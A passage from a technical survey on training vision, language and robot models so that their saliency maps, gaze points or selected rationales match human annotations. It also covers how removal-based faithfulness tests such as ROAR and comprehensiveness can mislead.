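People can also categorise pictures from these parts alone. In a separate test, participants had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. They reached their best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible, as long as players had favoured those pixels.

Linsley and colleagues then added attention modules to six layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Each module multiplies the layer's features by a mask, and the alignment loss is the distance between this mask and the click map. In the table, error is the share of images for which the network's top prediction was wrong. Match is the rank correlation with click maps, as a percentage of the correlation between two players (0.58).

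| Network and training | Error (%) | Match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, labels only | 63.68 | 43.61 |
| Plain, click maps | 61.32 | 31.18 |
| Attention, labels only | 53.90 | 64.21 |
| Attention, boxes around the clicks | 58.14 | 76.42 |
| Attention, click maps | 49.29 | 88.56 |

Click maps raised the match and lowered the error in the network with attention. In one control run, boxes raised the match by 12 points but also raised the error by 4. In the other, applying the click maps directly to the plain network's features lowered the error slightly, but the match fell to about 31%. A map of a different image would score roughly the same, because two players' maps of unrelated images still correlated at 0.18.

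The result with boxes also makes it less likely that the gain came only from regularisation, because if it did, any extra loss might have helped. But the gain shrank with more data. When the researchers trained on all of ImageNet, with click maps for about 16% of the images, the error fell only from 27.28% to 26.17%.

### Harmonised ImageNet models

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the gradient maps of 84 networks with the click maps. The best match was only 38% of the agreement between people, and the most accurate networks did worse. The researchers therefore designed a training method, the neural harmonizer, that minimises

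λ₁ Σ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + task loss + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's gradient map, φ is the click map and θ stands for the network's weights. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to one of several sizes, so the two maps only need to agree roughly. The function z rescales a map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The rescaling prevents training from lowering this loss by shrinking all the gradients together.

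For a vision transformer (ViT), harmonisation raised the match from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy by 4%. The training recipe may explain some of the accuracy gain. Fel and colleagues checked that the recipe without click maps only reproduced published results for two other networks, but they don't mention checking this for the ViT.

The match improved only for the kind of map that the loss targeted. Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, correlated with the clicks at 0.393 in the ordinary ViT and 0.38 in the harmonised one. Fel and colleagues conclude that harmonisation changed how the ViT uses visual information in its decisions, but not where it directs attention. Gaming could produce the same pattern, so the maps alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

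In a better test from the same paper, people and networks had to recognise animals from between 1% and 100% of the most important features, shown against a scrambled background. These features came from an earlier game between two human players, not from the training maps. The harmonised ViT needed to see about as much of them as people did, while the ordinary ViT needed to see more. This suggests that harmonisation affected the ViT's decisions as well as its gradients. But the test did not delete the important features from otherwise complete images, so the harmonised ViT might still have used the background when it was visible.

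In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest change to an image that alters a network's answer. In harmonised networks, these changes fell more on the clicked features, such as a monkey's face, than in any other network tested. The changes also had to be larger than in ordinary versions of the same networks.

This result concerns the networks' answers, so a shift common to all the logits could not have produced it. But it is still close to what harmonisation trains. A small change δ changes the output by about g · δ, where g is the gradient, and the smallest δ that produces a given change is proportional to g. The search followed gradients for only three steps, so it would tend to find changes wherever the gradients are large. A network could pass this test if it doesn't respond to slight changes in the background, even if it does respond when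 the whole background is removed.

In other follow-up work, *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) found harmonised networks slightly more human-like on two outside datasets, and *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) examined how well they predict neural responses. Neither comparison measures how much the networks rely on the features people clicked.

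### Reasoning steps tied to gaze

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) used human gaze to train a model that writes out its reasoning. They tracked the eyes of 58 people who answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. Of the 7,109 trials, 6,411 were for training and 698 for testing.

The model writes steps that each refer to a point in the image, such as "the blue line reaches 40 here (412, 230)". These points take the place of a saliency map. Training uses no separate alignment loss because the points are part of the text the model learns to imitate.

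A larger model wrote most of the training texts. It saw the image and the question but not the correct answer, and the researchers discarded texts with wrong answers or contradictory reasoning. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open vision-language model, on the remaining texts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. They compared six conditions:

- *Raw gaze* uses the recorded fixations, interleaved with what participants said aloud.
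- *Every fixation* requires a reasoning step for each place where the person looked.
- *Shuffled* does the same with fixations from a different example.
- *Selected fixations* lets the larger model leave some out but not add other points.
- *Flexible prior* gives it the fixations as hints, which it can ignore or supplement.
- *No gaze* gives it no fixations.

### Bits per fixation

The gaze score measures how well the model's points predict where people looked. Sarch and colleagues spread each point into a blurred spot, average the spots, and mix in a small uniform background. This gives a density q at every position. The score is the average, over all human fixations, of

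log₂(q / u)

where u is the density if people looked everywhere equally often. A score of 0 is no better than this uniform guess, and 1 bit means that the points make a typical fixation twice as likely.

Suppose a model outputs four widely separated points on an image scaled to 1,000 by 1,000 units. The spot around each point has a standard deviation of 70 units, and the background has a weight of 0.4. A fixation exactly on one of the points scores 2.4 bits, and one far from all of them scores −1.3 bits. If a person made one fixation of each kind, the average would be 0.54 bits. The human ceiling is 1.97 bits, which is the score from using half of the fixations to predict the other half.

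Sarch and colleagues fitted the spot size and background weight separately for each condition on 336 trials, then computed scores on the other 362. If a model's points are useless, the fitted background weight can be high, which keeps the score near zero. The score doesn't account for the order or duration of fixations, and Sarch and colleagues note that it doesn't capture the model's internal attention.

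The models might rank differently on another measure. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared image classifiers with gaze data that had not been used to train them. One type of network agreed almost perfectly with gaze on a measure of overlapping areas but had almost no linear correlation with it.

### The shuffled-gaze control

After supervised fine-tuning, Sarch and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and valid formatting but used no gaze data. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks.

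| Condition | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Bits, fine-tuned | Accuracy, after reinforcement | Bits, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gaze | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Shuffled | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Selected fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Flexible prior | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

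Using every fixation gave the best gaze score, but accuracy was more than 8 points lower than with no gaze training. Shuffling the fixations removed nearly all of the agreement with people but changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Shuffled gaze was slightly worse for counting and slightly better for visual search. A model can therefore point at places unrelated to the question and still answer correctly as often as one that points where people looked.

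This result resembles that of the random-region controls in visual question answering, except that here both versions did worse than training without annotations. Sarch and colleagues found that requiring a step for every fixation made the model keep re-examining the image, sometimes in loops. The format of the training texts probably caused the worse performance, regardless of which places they described.

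Gaze was more useful as a flexible prior. In a second control, shuffling the fixations used for that prior lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.4% and the gaze score from 0.84 to 0.68 bits. Correct fixations therefore raised accuracy by about 2 points compared with shuffled fixations and about 1 point compared with none. These differences are small, and the reported error margins come from repeated evaluations of a model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

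The larger model wrote the texts for selected fixations in three stages, but those for the flexible prior in one. Some of the 2.5-point difference between the two may come from this difference in procedure.

After reinforcement learning, the flexible prior was no more accurate than the no-gaze model, but its gaze score was still higher. Reinforcement learning also raised the no-gaze model's gaze score from 0.71 to 0.99 bits, although that model had never learned from human fixations. People often look at the places that help answer a question, so some agreement with human gaze comes from learning the task. With every fixation, accuracy rose by 9.4 points but the gaze score stayed almost the same.

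Gaze alignment and accuracy can change separately, though they sometimes improve together. With Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, the flexible prior produced the highest accuracy and the highest gaze score of the three gaze conditions tested. The flexible prior can make a model point where people look without lowering its accuracy, but the higher gaze score is not a reason to expect more correct answers.

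### Accurate points and reliance

Sarch and colleagues also checked whether the stated points were accurate. For 1,500 questions, they took one point from each model's reasoning and asked GPT-6.1-Sol, a language model, whether the point was on or near the thing described and whether the image supported the accompanying claim. After reinforcement learning, 74.9% of the points met both criteria with the flexible prior, compared with 70.5% without gaze. Two people who rated 100 of the outputs agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol on whether both criteria were met 86% and 84% of the time.

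Gaze training therefore made the written reasoning somewhat more accurate, but the check only compares the text with the image. As with the boxes on medical scans, pointing to the right place doesn't show that the model used that place to answer. The model still receives the whole image and could use other parts of it or rely on the question alone.

The paper gives a few examples where the model's internal attention concentrates near a point while the model writes that point's coordinates. These examples show what the model attends to when it outputs a location, which may differ from what it uses to choose the answer.

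The ablations offer indirect evidence that stating points improves accuracy on some questions. On CountQA, a difficult counting benchmark, the full method scored 41.8%. Removing the points from the training texts lowered this to 32.5%, while training on the points without the reasoning gave 40.3%. Pointing at each object in turn may help the model keep count. The no-gaze model scored 40.5%, so most of this benefit did not require human gaze.

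Sarch and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether changing the region the model cites changes its answer. If the model cites a bar in a chart, researchers could change the bar's height and repeat the question. If it points at seven birds, they could erase one, and the answer should become six. Edits of similar size elsewhere in the image should not change the answer. Running the same test on the no-gaze model would show whether gaze training had increased reliance on the cited evidence.

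Another test would leave the image unchanged and alter the coordinates in the model's written reasoning before it answers. This would measure how much the answer depends on the coordinates as text, rather than on the image region they refer to.

### A gaze marker for robots

In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing a gaze cue from the input to π₀, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. People demonstrated six tasks by operating the robot through a virtual-reality headset, which also recorded their gaze.

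The researchers trained π₀ in three ways. The first used no gaze data, and the second added a loss that pulled the model's attention towards the recorded gaze. For the third, they drew a crosshair on the camera image where the operator had looked. When the robot works alone, there is no operator gaze to use, so a small separate network predicts where to draw the crosshair.

| Task | No gaze | Gaze loss | Gaze marker |
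|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Insert toilet paper | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |

The gaze loss improved results on four tasks and worsened them on two, while the marker gave the best result on all six. Zhou and colleagues then ran the bowl-stacking model without the marker. Its success rate fell from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% achieved by the model trained with the gaze loss.

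Removing the marker tests whether the model relies on it, because the weights stay the same and only one known part of the input changes. The test measures the change in what the robot achieves rather than in an attention map. The gaze loss uses no marker, so to test that model, the researchers would have to change the objects people looked at or plant a shortcut. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut for a simulated car by adding icons to the camera image that revealed the driver's actions, but their saliency maps came from a vision-language model, not from people.

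The 14-point drop is uncertain. Each version made 50 attempts, with 36 successes against 29, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 33 points to a small gain. An image without a crosshair is also unlike the ones in training, which could lower success even if the crosshair's position didn't matter. Moving the crosshair to the wrong bowl would be more informative, because a robot that relied on its position should reach for that bowl.

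Another experiment with the rolling ball does show that the marker's position matters. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of marker. With a crosshair at random positions, the robot caught the ball in 10% of attempts, compared with 14% without a marker and 52% with predicted gaze. A crosshair on the ball's current position raised the rate to only 12%, but one on its calculated future position raised it to 38%. Much of the benefit of gaze in this task may therefore come from people looking ahead to where the ball will be.

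The robot can rely on the marker without relying on the evidence that people used. An operator looks at a bowl because of its colour and the instruction, but the robot can reach for whatever is under the crosshair. Its success then depends partly on how well the separate network predicts gaze.

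## Models that see only the words they select

A classifier with trained attention still receives the whole text, so it can rely on words outside the highlights. Select-then-classify models prevent this by using two networks. The selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, and the classifier predicts the label from those words alone. However, the selector's choice of words can itself reveal the label.

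### What the design guarantees

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits the first such method for text to Lei and colleagues in 2016. Their selector gives each word a probability, then draws a yes or no for it. The classifier learns to predict the label from the selected words, and the selector learns to pick words that help the classifier. Many versions add a penalty that keeps the selection short and coherent. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use

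λ₁ |share of words selected − s| + λ₂ Σ |Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁|

where Mₜ is 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 otherwise. The first term keeps the share of selected words close to a target s, such as 10%, and the second favours unbroken phrases. If human annotations are available, researchers can add an alignment loss that trains the selector to match them.

The classifier receives the selected words themselves, whereas in soft attention it receives representations that already contain information from other words. Changing an unselected word can therefore affect the prediction only by changing the selection network's output.

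Withholding text also tends to reduce accuracy. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) reports that three such methods made 13% to 22% more errors on IMDB film reviews than similar models that read the full text.

### A code made of punctuation

Suppose every review in a dataset contains a comma and a full stop, and half of the reviews are positive. The selector reads the whole review, works out the label correctly 95% of the time, and passes on a comma for "positive" or a full stop for "negative". The classifier can then reach 95% accuracy just by learning which label each mark stands for. But the comma isn't evidence that a review is positive, because every negative review contains one too. This problem is called label leakage, because the selection reveals the label regardless of what the selected words mean.

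An alignment loss would discourage this selector, since people rarely mark punctuation, but it might not remove the code. With punctuation, the earlier film review is "The plot drags, but the acting is absolutely superb throughout." People marked "acting is absolutely superb". If the selector chooses "acting", "absolutely", "superb" and the comma, token F1 is 0.75. For a negative review, it could choose three annotated words and a full stop. The classifier can then predict the label from the punctuation alone. Replacing the selected comma with a full stop would reveal this, because the prediction would change to "negative" although the selected words are still positive.

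Even a selection that exactly matches the annotators' can leak the label. The annotators knew the review was positive, so they marked the praise and left out "drags". To reproduce their choice, the selector must first predict the overall verdict, and the classifier can then infer that verdict from receiving only the praise.

### Checking selections with an independent classifier

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training favours such codes. The best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training penalises larger selections. For instance, the selector can choose any of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, but it needs only ten different choices to encode the digit.

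They found almost exactly this in L2X, an existing method. It selected one pixel per image, and its classifier recognised 96.0% of the digits.

To detect such codes, they proposed EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden, whatever the image shows. Since which pixels are hidden is unrelated to the label, this classifier has to learn from the visible ones. The researchers then give it the selector's choices. In the punctuation example, commas would appear equally often with both labels in its training data, so it would score 50%. Training a new classifier on the selections would not work as a check, because it could learn the code.

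REAL-X, their own selection method, trains its selector with this kind of independent classifier. BASE-X uses the same optimisation but trains the two networks jointly, so it serves as a control.

| Method | Accuracy, own classifier | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X's training would almost never have included an image with a single visible pixel, which may lower L2X's score. But one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits anyway. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is more informative about joint training, because both are optimised the same way.

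On chest X-rays, the three jointly trained methods were at least 73% accurate with their own classifiers but only 52% to 54% accurate with EVAL-X, where guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X ranked best, with an average of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. They therefore preferred BASE-X to the other two jointly trained methods, although its selections were no more useful to EVAL-X.

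EVAL-X tests whether the selected parts contain evidence, not whether the original classifier used it. The selection "acting", "absolutely", "superb" and a comma would probably pass even if the original classifier used only the comma. Training on human annotations may therefore make a code harder to detect with EVAL-X.

The check can also miss words selected only to fit a label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations from words statistically associated with the predicted label, using no other information about the model. With ten words per film review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, above the cut-off for detecting codes. Words such as "superb" are evidence of a positive review, but the method selected them to match a prediction that some other part of the text may have caused.

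### Features that the selection leaves out

A code can also hide a feature that the model uses. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of hot drinks in cold weather and cold drinks in warm weather. Temperature always matters, because it determines which sales count. But if the selector hides temperature only on warm days, and the model replaces hidden values with zero, a zero marks the day as warm for the classifier. The explanation for those days then omits temperature.

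Their theory predicts that with two equally likely conditions, jointly trained models can omit such a feature half of the time without losing accuracy. On artificial data of this kind, INVASE selected the deciding feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. Their own method replaces each hidden value with a random draw from the values the feature normally takes, so no particular value shows that the feature is hidden. It selected the deciding feature in essentially all cases.

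Ellinson and colleagues did not test this method on text. It may work less well there because they draw each replacement independently of the other features, and a random word in the middle of a sentence is often easy to recognise as out of place.

### Signs of leakage in text

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in text models by training another network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without any words. On IMDB reviews, the network correctly predicted the 2016 method's decisions 69.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For FRESH, which trains the selector and classifier separately, it was correct 54.2% of the time. Text length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters predicted the 2016 method's decisions better when they came from the selected text (57.8%) than from the full review (51.2%).

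These results show that the selections carried some information about the decisions in unintended forms, but they don't show that the classifiers used it. The pattern of positions also reveals how long the text is, which may be related to the label. Jacovi and Goldberg say only that the design doesn't rule out such codes.

Liu and colleagues found a real case much like the punctuation example. Given a positive review of a beer's appearance, the selector passed only a full stop to the classifier, which correctly predicted "positive". They describe the example as cherry-picked, so it does not show how common such cases are.

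To study how codes arise, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of each text, with no reward for accuracy. A new classifier trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on them, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the new classifier had learned from meaningless patterns. It did much worse on validation reviews, though, so it had probably memorised fragments rather than learned a consistent code. In joint training, a code could begin this way, because the selector would learn to pass on whatever patterns the classifier had memorised.

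Their test for codes uses a third network, an attacker, which picks words from each review to make the classifier predict the opposite label. In the punctuation example, it would pick the comma from a negative review. Attacks on the standard method succeeded very often. But a negative hotel review may also praise the breakfast, and the attacker could pick that praise, so a successful attack does not prove that the classifier uses meaningless words.

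Liu and colleagues then trained the classifier to favor no class when given the attacker's selections, and the success rate fell to about 50%. On reviews of hotel service, token F1 with human annotations rose from 33.5% to 47.1%, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. Nobody could have told from accuracy alone that the first selector chose worse words. The rise in overlap is better evidence than usual because the selectors were not trained on annotations, but the text experiments used only one random seed.

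### Selections that people misread as reasons

A selection can mislead people even when its words are sensible and the classifier uses them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a selector, trained on human annotations, that is given the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". But annotators would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can therefore classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but give the classifier "disappointed" instead.

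If the selector passes "disappointed" to the classifier only after classifying a review as negative, the classifier can rely on that word to predict a negative review. The overlap score is perfect, and the classifier does use the selected word. Yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would change the prediction. A user would attribute the error to how the model handles "disappointed" and would not notice its bias against films about Iran. This hypothetical example shows how rewarding agreement with people could hide a shortcut that selection without that reward might reveal.

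Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people naturally read a selection either as a summary from which the model then made its decision or as evidence for a decision it had already made. A select-then-classify model doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct, because the selector may have decided in advance without showing what it based the decision on.

They propose reversing the order. The classifier first predicts a label from the full text, and the selector then looks for words from which the same classifier predicts the same label. This guarantees that the selected words support the decision, and because the classifier reads the full text, its accuracy does not fall. But the selected words may not have caused the decision. "Disappointed" could pass this check even if "Iran" had the larger effect on the prediction from the full review.

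### Training for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility together

UNIREX, the framework of Chan and colleagues, also lets the classifier read the full text. A selector ranks the words, and training combines four losses:

total loss = task loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × alignment loss

The comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses reward good scores on the two removal tests. Picking the top-ranked words is not differentiable, so if the selector and classifier are separate networks, the selector learns only from the human annotations. The two losses train the classifier to rely more on the words the selector picks.

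The table shows results for short film reviews. Integrated Gradients provides the highlights in the first two rows, and a trained selector provides them in the others.

| Training | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Removal losses | 48.1 | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| Alignment loss | – | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% |
| All losses, separate networks | 85.8 | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
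| All losses, shared encoder | 82.6 | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |

Training the selector only to match human annotations produced highlights that were hardly more faithful than those of the ordinary classifier. Across the five datasets, this version had the best plausibility scores but the worst faithfulness scores of the methods trained on annotations. Adding the removal losses more than doubled comprehensiveness and lowered accuracy by about one point. Part of the gain in comprehensiveness is evidence only that the optimisation worked, because training targeted the same kind of score.

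Other trade-offs were smaller. Combining the alignment loss with only the comprehensiveness loss raised comprehensiveness to 0.350 but left sufficiency at 0.310. A larger output network for the selector raised AUPRC from 82.6 to 84.5 but worsened sufficiency from 0.113 to 0.154.

Chan and colleagues also replaced the selector with fixed annotations and trained the classifier to rely on them. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 with real annotations and 0.242 with inverted ones, so by this measure the classifier could learn to depend on either. Sufficiency was better with real annotations (0.249) than with inverted ones (0.357). Accuracy was 93.8% with real annotations, 93.5% with inverted ones and 94.1% with random ones, so using the real human annotations made no clear difference to accuracy.

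In a user study, five people saw 50 reviews with highlights and guessed which label the model had predicted. They were right 83.6% of the time with UNIREX's separate networks, but 41.2% with A2R+P, a select-then-classify model trained on human annotations. They were slightly more confident in their guesses about A2R+P, although agreement between participants was low. A2R+P's highlights matched the annotations well, but the model often predicted the wrong label. Participants therefore saw words that supported the right label and assumed the model had chosen it.

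## Removal tests and how their scores can mislead

UNIREX trains a model on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the same scores researchers use to judge whether its explanations are faithful. Both scores measure how much the model's confidence changes when words are removed from a text. Most models are not trained on such texts, so the change can reflect how unusual the text is as well as the evidence it has lost.

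### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar input

Suppose a model is 90% confident that the film review "The plot drags but the acting is absolutely superb throughout" is positive, and that deleting "acting is absolutely superb" lowers its confidence to 45%. The deletion also leaves ungrammatical text, "The plot drags but the throughout". If deleting four other words lowered the confidence to 50%, most of the drop would have little to do with which words were deleted.

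Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, so the ordinary network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

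Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe the problem differently. They argue that, for a single trained model, removing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. Their concern is what determines the model's response to the removal. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment data, so the response depends largely on BERT's pretrained weights, the training settings and the random seed. The importance score therefore partly reflects these factors, although people expect it to show what the model learned about sentiment.

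The method of removal also affects accuracy. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when Hase and colleagues replaced words' numerical vectors with zeros than when they replaced the same words with the placeholder.

To make incomplete texts familiar to the model, they trained it on each text alongside a copy with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average and made models much more accurate on incomplete ones. It also changed the removal scores. The table gives comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for words chosen by LIME.

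| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (SNLI) | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Yes/no questions | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Clinical trial reports | 47.60 | 33.97 |
| Fact-checking | 33.86 | 22.06 |
| Reading comprehension | 39.75 | 28.57 |

When they instead tried many random selections of words and kept the best, comprehensiveness on the yes/no questions fell by 24.16 points. But for Integrated Gradients on SNLI, comprehensiveness rose from 34.01 to 43.22.

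The drop in scores may overstate how wrong the original scores were. A model trained on fragments may learn to use several pieces of evidence, so that it can still answer when one is missing. Removing the top-ranked words would then lower its confidence less because it relies on them less. The remedy also has to be part of training, so researchers comparing a model trained on human annotations with an ordinary one would have to train both on incomplete texts from the start.

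### Better scores with the same highlights

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how far removal scores can move without any improvement in the explanations. Its experiments changed only the model's confidence on incomplete film reviews, keeping the predictions and highlights for complete reviews the same. The table gives the scores before and after this change. Lower sufficiency is better.

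| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

On average, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 and sufficiency improved by 0.05. For yes/no questions, the gains were 0.63 and 0.20. Sufficiency had less room to improve on the film reviews because the highlighted words alone already gave the model an average confidence of 85.8%. Comprehensiveness had far more room to rise because the model's confidence on the rest of the review was 77.7%, and lowering that confidence raises the score.

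These gains are close to the maximum. If a model is 90% confident in its prediction for the full text, comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.90 and sufficiency cannot go below −0.10. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is therefore at most 1. On the yes/no questions, this difference rose from 0.05 to 0.88 on average.

Random highlights could score higher than a saliency method. On the reading-comprehension data, comprehensiveness for random words rose from 0.10 to 0.75, well above LIME's original 0.31. The same thing happened on the film reviews and the yes/no questions, but the figures for random words are identical in those two datasets, so one set may be a copying error.

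The experiment changed the scores on purpose, so it does not show how often ordinary training inflates them. Training on removal losses makes inflated scores more likely, because a model can lower those losses partly by responding to the fact that words are missing, much as UpDn seems to have done with the uncertainty loss. After such training, researchers need a different test of faithfulness.

### Retraining after removal

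Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of seeing unfamiliar inputs. They rank the pixels of every image with a saliency method, replace the top-ranked share with the average colour in both the training and test images, and train a new network from scratch. If the method found important pixels, the new network should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels replaced.

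They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made this ranking look useful. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

On photographs, gradient maps and Integrated Gradients did no better under ROAR than choosing pixels at random, although both had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, did far better. The comparison required 2,700 training runs, with five networks trained on each of 540 modified datasets.

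The main objection to retraining is that the retrained network is a different model from the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it does not fall, either the pixels did not matter or other pixels contain the same information.

The objection is more serious for models trained on human annotations. Suppose researchers delete the words that annotators marked from every training and test text, then train a new classifier. Its accuracy shows how well the remaining words predict the label. The result would be the same whether the original model had learned from the annotations or ignored them, because the test doesn't use the original model. If the researchers instead delete the words that the original model's saliency map ranks highest, the test uses the model's map but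 not its decisions.

The shape of a map also affects its ROAR score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph without using any model to choose the pixels. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle of the same total size. Scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that show much the same thing, while a rectangle can hide a whole bird.

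Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network that produced a map, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74, though some of the differences were small. The same effect may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed seemed to remove whole objects.

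Training on boxes or object masks also tends to make saliency maps more compact. An aligned map could therefore score better on ROAR because of its shape, even if it is no better at showing which pixels the network used.

### Recalculating importance at each step

Repeated evidence is a particular problem in text. If a review says "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful map might highlight only "great". If researchers then mask that word and retrain, the new model can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the map looks unfaithful.

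*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) solves this with Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, recalculates importance with the new model, and masks the next 10%. In the example, the second model's map should highlight "liked", which Recursive ROAR then masks too.

A summary score compares the model's performance when words are masked according to the saliency method with its performance when they are masked at random. A score of 0 means that the saliency method did no better than random choice. The maximum score of 100 would mean that performance dropped immediately to the level it reaches when every word is masked. The table shows some of the results for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

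| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradients | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (SNLI) | 36.5 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Short film reviews | 15.7 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Long film reviews | 29.8 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 66.5 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Artificial stories, three facts needed | 77.7 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

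No method was best across all tasks and models. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was worse than random choice for the LSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure faithfulness separately for each task and model. A good result for attention in one classifier is therefore little reason to trust attention in another, especially if an alignment loss has changed that attention.

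Recursive ROAR is practical for small models but still takes a lot of computation. Ten levels of masking with five random seeds require about 50 training runs for each combination of dataset, model and saliency method. Integrated Gradients alone took about two thirds of the total computing time. Madsen and colleagues expect the test to be difficult to apply to large language models, and say it evaluates a type of model rather than one trained model. It therefore would not show a company whether its own hate speech classifier uses the highlighted words.

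Masking can also reveal the label. Suppose the saliency method highlights "bad" as evidence in negative reviews, and the researchers mask it there. Any remaining "bad" is a sign of a positive review, and the retrained model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues say such leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. Deleting the words that humans annotated would cause the same problem, because positive reviews would keep only their criticism and negative ones only their praise.

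### Human annotations in removal tests

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested human annotations on six datasets with four kinds of model and found that the annotations often do not do well in removal tests. They should do well if people mark all the evidence and the model uses that evidence.

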